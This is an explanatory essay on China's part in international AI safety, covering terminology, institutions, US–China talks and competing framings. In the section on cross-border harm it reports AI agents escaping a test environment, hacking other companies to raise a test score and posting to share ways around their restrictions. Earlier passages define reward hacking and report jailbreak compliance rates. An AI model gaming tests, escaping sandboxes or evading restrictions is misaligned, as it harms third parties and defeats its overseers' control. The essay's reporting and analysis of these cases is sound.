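# China's Part in International AI Safety: Institutions, Alignment Research and Guardrails

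## What the debate is about and who takes part

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scientists in Western countries gave most of the early warnings. For years outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists and officials shared their concern, according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Laboratories and universities in China now publish research on making models safe, state-affiliated bodies test models and write standards, and officials discuss AI risk with the United States. People dispute how much of this activity reduces the danger and how much serves other aims of the Chinese state. The American and Chinese governments also disagree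 about what to do. In November 2026 President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Why China matters to AI safety

China has several developers near the frontier. A review by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted nine leading ones: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun (summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cited a Silicon Valley consensus that their best models were roughly six months behind the best American ones in August 2026. With a gap that short, a dangerous ability that first appears in an American model will probably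 appear in a Chinese one within a year or so.

Most of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was then the largest such model in the world, according to *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A developer that only sells access over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off users, but one that has published the weights can do neither for copies that run elsewhere. The Chinese experts who drafted a national risk framework warned in 2025 that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", as quoted in Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

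Cost limits the danger somewhat. Webster noted that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But Meinhardt and Nong reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models have users all over the world. The safeguards that a Chinese company builds in or leaves out therefore affect people in other countries too.

China is also the main rival of the United States in AI. If each side fears that the other will get ahead, both have reason to cut back on testing and precautions and to refuse any slowdown. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Communist Party phrase that Sheehan translated as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Trump said after meeting Xi in September 2026 that the United States still meant to outpace China, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), from the Special Competitive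 Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. Some in Washington see Chinese AI itself as the danger. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, another American think tank, opens with a chapter on how China's advanced AI threatens US national security.

### The basic terms

Chinese and Western experts share a working vocabulary, at least nominally. The glossary of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers most of it. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the report, two of the senior advisers came from Tsinghua University, and one of the writers came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. This involvement does not commit the Chinese government to the report's contents.

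Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model learns to rewrite the tests and leaves the program broken, it is misaligned, however skilled it is.

Misuse risk is the danger that someone will deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as when a terrorist group asks a model how to make a chemical weapon. The model may be working as its developer designed it, so better alignment with the user's wishes would not help and could make matters worse.

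Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In 2021, Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, and several coauthors described one way this could happen, in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. Sheehan quotes their warning that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic."

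An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a body, usually government-run, that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions.

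Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, such as the US–China dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Track 2 talks are unofficial ones between experts or former officials. Scott Singer, who cowrote the Carnegie article on China's risk framework, convenes such meetings between American and Chinese AI experts. Track 2 participants can usually speak more freely, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

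### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of the disagreement over what China means by AI safety comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The word appears in the Chinese terms for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全), and in official use it extends to political stability and control of content. Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice shapes what readers think Chinese officials are worried about.

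One phrase from Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 shows how this happens. The Chinese text, in Xi (2026), *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, has 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, literally "ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable". The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has "make sure that AI is safe, secure and controllable". The translator may have split *anquan* into two words and dropped "reliable", or may have used "secure" to mean "reliable". A reader of the English cannot tell which, and sees two distinct goals where the Chinese has one ambiguous word. For a shorter version of the phrase elsewhere in the speech, the state news agency Xinhua used only one of the two senses, "secure and controllable", in *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

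Party leaders had used the formula for years before 2024, and Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. Xi's speech contains both senses in a single passage. He asked that AI always remain under human control, a central concern of safety researchers, and then objected to countries that place their own *anquan* above that of others, which is a complaint about national security policy and probably about American export controls.

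The confusion matters when people judge what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose title promises AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need to prevent catastrophe. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, objected that 10 of the 17 had also contributed to national standards on AI *anquan* with a quite different emphasis. Those standards require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and the list of 31 risks to test for begins with violations of "core socialist values". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise traced the Chinese standards for generative AI to the leadership's concern about content the Party finds objectionable. Passing these "safety"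 tests may therefore mean mainly that a Chinese model avoids forbidden political topics.

Official uses of the word do not always refer to censorship, though. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, alongside provisions on food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. They addressed content from generative AI in a separate section. Sheehan inferred that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. The surrounding words are often the best guide to the meaning, and when they leave it unclear, some translators give both meanings. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, has "Safety" in its headline but "Safety/Security" in the text.

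The distinction between safety and security is less tidy in English than this account suggests. Britain's AI Safety Institute has become the AI Security Institute, a change that is hard even to express with *anquan*, which means both. "Control" has a similar double meaning in Chinese politics. SCSP asked whose control Xi means when he calls for human control over AI. Western safety researchers would share the Party's alarm at a model that escaped its operators, but not at one that helped citizens get around censorship.

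### Alignment research and international guardrails

"Cooperation on AI safety" can refer to research on making models safe or to agreements between states, and the two work in different ways.

Countries can share research methods and tests without a formal agreement between their governments. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AISI, to test Chinese and foreign models for severe risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The results are useful if the tests are sound, regardless of relations between Beijing and London.

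International guardrails are agreements in which states accept limits on what they build or do, or promise to warn one another of danger. The clearest example so far is a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. (Official American documents now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, without implying a system more capable than people.) The channel may keep an accident from turning into a crisis between two armed powers, but it does not make AI models safer, and neither government agreed to slow development.

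Chinese alignment papers are weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on its AI industry, because university groups wrote much of that work and only the Party's leaders could accept such a limit. Official documents about risk also need careful interpretation. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 risk framework was a plan for technical standards, mainly for domestic use, and did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. A failed negotiation between governments is also no evidence that Chinese researchers do poor work or do not care about the risks.

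Some well-known documents on limits to AI do not bind any state. In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing recommended red lines that AI development should not cross. Two months later, the Chinese company Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

The two activities also sometimes depend on each other. States could hardly agree to ban a dangerous capability without a test for it that both sides trust. During the Cold War the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because each side was safer if the other had it. Sheehan, who drew this comparison in 2024, added that no equivalent yet existed for AI. Politics can also hinder research. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted several meetings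 on AI safety, on a list of organisations with which American firms may not trade. The listing still permits non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expected it to frighten researchers off.

### The actors

The table lists the main kinds of participant, of which independent groups are the least familiar. One of these, Concordia AI, evaluates models and covers Chinese policy in its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its nearest Western counterparts include the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies from several countries in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

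| Kind of actor | Role | China | United States and other Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries and regulators | Make rules, negotiate | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Foreign Affairs | White House, US Commerce Department, UK technology ministry |
| Standards bodies | Write technical standards and guidance | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | US National Institute of Standards and Technology |
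| Safety institutes | Study risks, represent their country abroad | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart |
| Think tanks | Advise and analyse | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which also tests models | Carnegie Endowment, CNAS, SCSP |
| Universities and laboratories | Do research | Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Stanford University, University of California, Berkeley, Mila in Montreal |
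| Companies | Build and release models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Independent groups | Evaluate and report | Concordia AI | Future of Life Institute |

The two sides are less alike than the rows suggest. TC260 answers to the CAC, the country's most powerful internet regulator, and its risk framework drew on companies such as Alibaba and Huawei as well as on universities. DigiChina pointed out that CnAISDA's members are all subject to state supervision. The most influential people also differ. Company executives often dominate the American debate, whereas in China, Sheehan observed, academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders say much less in public. A Chinese professor at an international meeting may therefore have better access to policymakers than the head of a Chinese AI company.

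SCSP divided the Chinese bureaucracy into two camps, though it noted that they blur in practice. In its account, the Ministry of State Security and the CAC care most about control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry care most about the speed of adoption. The scientists and officials who work on frontier risks, some of them close to the Ministry of Science and Technology, appear to have far less authority than either camp. They are also the Chinese participants whom foreign safety researchers are most likely to meet.

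## How Western and Chinese voices describe China's part

Whether China is helping to make AI safer depends partly on what its officials and companies intend, which outsiders have to infer. Seven descriptions of China's part recur, four mostly in Western writing and three in Chinese. Several could be true at once. For example, a government can worry about dangerous AI and also hope that such worries will slow its rival. The table lists what we would expect to see if each description were true, and what would count against it.

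| Description of China | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary partner | Narrow, reciprocal safety arrangements work while the rivalry goes on | Beijing refuses cheap reciprocal arrangements, or agrees to them and never uses them |
| A rival whose progress rules out slowing down | American developers test less when Chinese models are close behind, and Beijing bargains more readily when it is far behind | American developers are no more careful with a long lead, or Beijing makes real concessions while close behind |
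| A source of unsafe models | Chinese models help with dangerous requests more often than American ones of similar ability and openness | Outside tests of several new Chinese models in a row find no such difference |
| A state that uses safety talk for advantage | Beijing backs limits that bind others, and loses interest as it catches up | Beijing accepts a costly limit on its own developers because of a danger unrelated to political content |
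| A responsible power that keeps AI under human control | Chinese rules cover loss of control and weapons, and regulators enforce them | Developers release powerful models without such tests, and regulators let them |
| A country whose development others block in the name of safety | American restrictions hit harmless uses, and hit China alone | The restrictions follow specific military or misuse risks, and ease when those risks fall |
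| A spokesman for developing countries | Poorer countries gain a say in the rules as well as models and training | Beijing settles the rules with Washington alone, or its partners get products without influence |

Some evidence fits too many of these descriptions to help much in choosing between them. A sincere partner would probably sign a joint statement about AI risk, but so would a government that wants its rival to slow down. A rule that costs Chinese companies money and has nothing to do with politics would be more informative.

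### Partner or rival

People who see China as a necessary partner argue that neither the United States nor China can manage the dangers of AI alone. Kelly, an officer of the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, called cooperation on those dangers "a strategic choice" rather than a concession in *Ahead of Beijing*. Kelly had already made the same case in Shanghai and Beijing, focusing on loss of control. Kelly added that if Americans stayed away, the risk would be no smaller and others would build the frameworks without them.

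The case for engaging with China does not depend on trusting Beijing, according to Alvin Graylin, a fellow of the Asia Society in New York who attended the World AI Conference in July 2026. Graylin thought the sceptics were right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). On this view, an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on having none and gives each side something new to check. Graylin cited as a precedent the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which Washington and Moscow signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Graylin left the conference doubting that Chinese regulators would respond to proposals about loss of control. Proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks seemed more promising.

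The fullest statement of the rival view is *2028* (2026), which the American developer Anthropic published on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. Anthropic considers computing power, or compute, the most important input to frontier AI. Companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips, and Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It argued that Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but not the chips. In its account, they have stayed within months of the frontier by smuggling in American chips or using them in foreign data centres, where US export law does not reach, and by "distilling" American models. Distilling here means opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, collecting the models' answers and training their own models to reproduce them.

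Anthropic estimated that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed both routes. In its first scenario for 2028, Washington has done so. New American capabilities reach China only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies set the rules in the meantime. In the second scenario, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, the Party uses them for repression and hacking, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

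Anthropic also argues that a long lead would relieve the pressure close rivals feel to cut back on testing and regulation. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Its position is that the United States has to hold China back first and can then be careful, which stops short of saying that China's progress rules out caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to that view in July, when he called China surpassing the United States in AI the "biggest risk", above safety and job losses, as quoted in *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026).

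Anthropic's argument is incomplete because the measures it recommends (tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI) would not require any American company to use its lead for testing. In the favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so apparently nobody has used it to slow down. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict, which does not make its argument wrong but is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

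The claim that talks go best when the United States is far ahead has since been partly tested. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September 2026, when Chinese models were only about six months behind. This suggests that modest agreements do not need a lead of a year or two. But according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Bessent had said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. A defender of Anthropic's view could therefore say that even a short lead had helped.

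Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of Anthropic's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The most important was Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military capability into use in weeks. Ding answered that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He added that China is not especially quick to adopt new technology, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a two-year lead matters less, and the side effects of chip controls matter more, such as the growth of a Chinese chip industry that later controls could not restrict.

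A reader objected that Ding hardly allowed for AI that speeds up its own development. The objection seems strong for cyberattacks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, could find software flaws and chain them together by itself. An attacker with such a model does not need to retrain an army. For the wider economy and most of the armed forces, Ding's history is probably the better guide.

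Ding also doubted that a large American lead would make AI safer, citing a formal model of a race in which extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger. Ding thought chip controls could damage cooperation, especially if chips one day include mechanisms for verifying an agreement. Ding did not claim to have settled the question and called for more research.

### Unsafe models

The third Western description concerns the models themselves. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, wrote *Red Lines* for CNAS in June 2026. It distinguishes two ways Chinese AI could harm the United States. The Party may use it directly, for instance in weapons or surveillance, or the models may spread abroad and do damage without any order from Beijing. For example, an open-weight model with weak safeguards could help Russian or North Korean hackers.

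Remler drew on a test that asks models harmful questions about biology. Refusals fell sharply when Chinese developers moved to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98 per cent of the questions to 6 per cent, and ByteDance's Doubao models from 96 to 7 per cent. The rates recovered only after public tests had exposed the fall. Remler inferred that developers add safeguards to match published scores and do not carry them from one generation to the next. Anthropic cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models.

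These differences are too large to dismiss, but the charge has weak points. Remler concluded that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks, despite reporting a few paragraphs earlier that models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking now refuse most harmful biological questions. The DeepSeek model was a year old when Anthropic cited it, although Anthropic added that a newer model, Kimi K2.5, also did badly in April 2026. Openness also complicates the comparison, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model at little cost, and Remler acknowledged that American open-weight models share this weakness. A fair test would compare Chinese and American open models. Remler also complained that the most rigorous Western studies of AI and biological weapons leave out Chinese systems, so the evidence is thin for both critics and defenders of those systems.

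People who accept that Chinese models are less safe can still disagree about what to do. Remler wanted the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and also favoured tighter export controls. Chinese developers told Graylin that the controls were part of the problem, because a laboratory short of chips has fewer to spare for testing. One could check this by comparing companies. If it is true, Alibaba and ByteDance, which Anthropic says train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, should test more thoroughly than rivals with fewer chips; if they do not, the shortage is probably an excuse.

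### Safety talk as strategy

Remler is also among those who think Beijing uses the language of safety for other ends. Remler called the whole Chinese system of AI governance "an instrument of political control", citing the political requirements in Chinese rules and the access to training data that they give the authorities. In the same report, Remler described Western safety researchers who favour cooperation as "willfully ignorant" of how the Party treats the subject. Remler also noted that Chinese diplomats leave terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad, and took this as a way of hiding what the terms mean at home.

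The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, made a different version of the charge. It argued that China knows it is behind in models and chips, and that its "net advantage" lies in slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Some who hold this view add that Beijing would cheat on any agreement.

The second version doesn't fit well with what Chinese experts asked for in May 2026. Their published proposals included shared terms, exchanges on testing, incident reports and limits on AI in nuclear command. None of these would noticeably slow an American laboratory. Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference also told Graylin what they wanted from Washington, and they most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. If Beijing is using safety talk for advantage, it is more likely trying to loosen the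 restrictions on China.

Some Chinese analysts describe the talks as a strategic opportunity. Huang Ping saw the new official dialogue as a narrow window in which China could engage different American interest groups and secure a place in global AI governance, according to Sinocism's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026). American officials also hope to gain from safety talks. In May, Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. values" into AI practice and then spreading them worldwide. An agreement can still be useful when either side has mixed motives.

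Contributors to AI Frontiers took a middle position in 2025. They considered the Chinese effort real but small, and secondary to economic growth. They proposed judging its seriousness by whether companies kept their safety commitments and whether CnAISDA, which had mainly represented China abroad, would take on work at home. By then, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

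### The quarrel over the "AI race"

Many of these arguments depend on the idea that the two countries are in a race. American companies have long found this idea useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its spread to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data, and warned that the United States would fall behind China if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

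Critics on all sides object to the race story, for different reasons. Anthropic disliked the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and Anthropic expects an open-ended contest. The same paper, however, also describes the competition as "in large part a race for compute". Remler objected that a race directs attention to who is ahead, when a Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own threatens Americans whether or not an American model is better. Remler argued that policymakers who watch only the gap between the two countries' models grow complacent when it widens and defeatist when it narrows, and should instead ask what dangerous things Chinese models can already do.

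The most developed Chinese critique came from Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua University. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the idea of an AI race hides how much each country's AI development depends on suppliers, researchers and open-source software from elsewhere. Xiao also argues that it rewards speed, so companies and governments share less information and give less attention to risk, and that it breeds mistrust, because each side sees even the other's precautions as hostile.

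Xiao then described how mistrust could turn an accident into a crisis. If one country's AI system malfunctions and disrupts a network in the other, the failure may look like a deliberate attack. AI systems act fast, so officials would have little time to find out what happened, and the less they trust the other government, the more likely they are to assume it attacked them. This danger is more specific than "racing", and it would remain even if both countries' models were well aligned.

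The point about interdependence seems the weakest of the three, since countries that share suppliers can still race. But Xiao and Anthropic nearly agree on the effects of speed, as both think close competition makes developers careless. Anthropic would widen the gap by holding China back, while Xiao would let the competition continue and manage the risks separately. The choice between these approaches depends a good deal on whether restrictions can create a long lead. Graylin judged that chip controls have hampered Chinese laboratories, but that the laboratories have reorganised around them and further tightening would achieve less. China Books Review's *Before parity* assumes that China will catch up and recommends that Washington use the time left to shape norms through "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation".

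### What Chinese officials and state media say

Chinese officials describe their country as a responsible power. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation", China Daily reported, and in July Xi asked that it always remain under human control. Paul Triolo recalled in the Asia Society collection that a leading safety researcher at the Shanghai conference joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". However, Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. They said the laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Xi's remarks are therefore weak evidence until they appear in rules that companies have to follow.

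Chinese officials and state media also describe China as a country that others are trying to hold down. On 1 June 2026, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, combined this complaint with a friendlier message in the commentary *推动人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域* (2026) ("Make AI a new frontier for China–US cooperation"). The commentary presents competition as natural, so long as it is healthy, and AI that benefits all humanity as the two countries' greatest common interest in the field. It also accuses "some people" in the United States of having a zero-sum mentality and using investment limits, chip export controls and restrictions on cloud computing as weapons. It says that China will defend its right to develop and that the world does not want an "AI iron curtain". Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, considered the commentary one of Beijing's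 clearest accounts of how AI fits into relations with Washington.

The commentary is about cooperation but contains little about safety. It refers to "risks and challenges" but names no specific danger from AI. Most of its examples of cooperation are commercial, such as a joint project between Lenovo and Nvidia. Someone who read only this text would conclude that Beijing mainly wanted trade in chips and models to continue.

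Other state outlets were harsher. Liang and Hu were replying to Brian Mast, chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had described the United States as the "superhero" of global AI and China as the "supervillain". People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry.

According to Remler, Washington has justified its export controls on military and intelligence grounds, so the complaint about development blocked "in the name of safety" comes partly from the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The complaint fits Anthropic's argument better, since Anthropic does hold that keeping China behind would make AI safer. The Fudan University researchers correctly understood Anthropic's paper as a call to slow China's AI development.

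The researchers also gave evidence that the blockade is incomplete. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none when the researchers wrote. They blamed American conditions, including a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States, but also mentioned Beijing's reluctance to rely on a supply that Washington could cut off.

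The third official description, China as a spokesman for developing countries, often appears alongside the other two. A People's Daily article under the byline Huan Yu Ping (2026) called for global governance that shares the benefits of AI more equally among nations. Remler saw calculation here too, since at the United Nations Beijing can assemble a majority of developing countries and keep non-governmental organisations out. Still, many governments want what China offers. Graylin reported that when the UN collected views for its first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. China can thus speak for many poorer countries on access to AI without representing anyone's views on catastrophic risk.

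### Where the Chinese experts differ

Several Chinese scholars published essays within a few days of Trump's arrival in Beijing on 13 May. They did not speak for the government, but such views help shape the domestic debate, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. All of them wanted official China-US talks on AI, but they disagreed about the scope and terms of the talks and who else should have a say.

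Xiao wrote that calls for sweeping frameworks "may be unrealistic" and that the two countries should begin with a short agenda: technical exchanges on testing, exercises that rehearse AI failures, common definitions and a way to communicate about incidents. Four months later, the two presidents agreed on a channel similar to the last of these. In the collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao also asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" but did not name any change that Beijing should make.

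Sun Chenghao, who works at the same centre, proposed much more. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* began with the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Biden had endorsed in November 2024. Sun suggested that China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. They could also make it more specific by breaking nuclear operations into steps and identifying the risk AI poses at each. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and possibly undesirable, so the two sides would have to agree on red lines for its use there. Outside the military field, Sun hoped they would come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers", and suggested talks on jobs, climate, disease and ethics as well as loss of control. An agenda this long is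 open to Xiao's objection, and it could also let both governments report progress on climate models while avoiding the harder subjects.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai was more concerned with the terms of cooperation. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) accepted exchanges on incident reporting, testing methods and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but argued that China could not treat one country's test results as an international standard and that safety testing must not become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights or training data. Bessent's remark about values makes Cai's fear of American rules presented as neutral plausible. But if inspectors could not examine the models, countries could still share warnings and vocabulary, while a binding limit on what models can do would be hard to verify. Cai also insisted that developing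 countries help to write the rules, and that global governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

That fits poorly with *The Great Changes in the World and the Way for China* (2026), an essay from CICIR, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing. The essay places relations between China and the United States in a new phase of "strategic stalemate", in which the two powers need a stable way to coexist. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the CICIR group argued that only these two countries have the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance. Sun had denied wanting a "G2", or joint rule by the two countries, but also thought no framework could work without both. The CICIR group gave loss of control over AI more weight than one might expect from a foreign policy institute, and warned that it could set off nuclear,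 biological and financial crises. Because the essay appeared in Chinese, it is somewhat better evidence of the domestic debate than articles written in English for foreigners.

The group cited Mythos as a sign that AI was advancing fast and that the world needed to manage the risks together. Three weeks later, however, Li Yan, another CICIR official, argued that Mythos made it more urgent for China to develop its own technology. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of the danger of misuse, and Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, described the result as "an exclusive AI club" and an escalation of technological containment. Li did note that the restriction shut out most countries, which counts against reading it as aimed at China. American companies will probably withhold more models on safety grounds. Officials who agree with the group would see each case as a reason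 to talk, while those who agree with Li would see it as a reason to catch up faster.

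## The argument that AI safety is a shared global problem

People who want China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety usually rely on some version of one argument, which appeals to self-interest and requires no goodwill on either side. It has four premises:

1. Serious harm from AI in one country can reach people in others.
2. The overall risk depends on the least careful developer.
3. Rivalry pushes each side to cut safety work.
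4. One side can share its safety methods without losing the use of them.

If all four premises are true, each government has a selfish reason to help the other's developers be careful, and both would gain from a less intense rivalry. The argument could still hold in part if one premise were false. If rivalry had no effect on safety work, for instance, there would still be a case for sharing methods, but a weaker one for agreeing on a slower pace.

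### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI agents had taken over a defunct German software wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times, partly to share ways around their restrictions, as Imran Khalid recounted in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). The damage in Germany was slight, but an American company's agents had misused a foreign server without anyone telling them to.

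Biological weapons are the other standard example. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that a weapon developed with AI by a non-state group could be catastrophic for both countries (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*). McGuire doubts that China would keep its promises on AI, so belief in a shared risk extends well beyond enthusiasts for cooperation. It has Chinese support too. Xiao wrote in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that sustained dialogue is a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders. Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that no "winner" of an AI race could escape these risks (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

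Many harms from AI, however, stay within one country. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice to patients in Chengdu is mainly a Chinese problem. The premise that harms cross borders holds for cyberattacks, engineered diseases, agents that escape their operators' control and accidents involving armed forces, so the rest of the argument should cover only these.

Western writers usually use the premise to explain why Americans should care how Chinese companies behave, but it gives China at least as much reason to care how American companies behave. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, says that the Chinese leadership probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control and sees a hurried American one as the most likely source of an uncontrollable model.

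### The least careful developer

To illustrate the second premise with invented numbers, suppose there are only two developers, one in each country, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period. Suppose also that the two risks are independent, meaning that a disaster at one developer does not change the chance of one at the other. The chance that both avoid disaster is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75 per cent.

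If one developer cuts its chance to 1 per cent and the other does nothing, the total falls to 5.95 per cent. If both make the cut, it falls to 1.99 per cent. Once the first developer has made its cut, it has little left to gain from working on its own models. Removing its last 1 per cent would lower the total by less than one percentage point, whereas helping the other developer get from 5 to 1 per cent would lower it by almost four.

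The total risk therefore depends on every developer, and it can't be lower than the risk from the least careful one. It also rises with the number of developers. Ten developers with a 5 per cent risk each would give a total of about 40 per cent, so an arrangement that covered only one company in each country would leave most of the danger in place.

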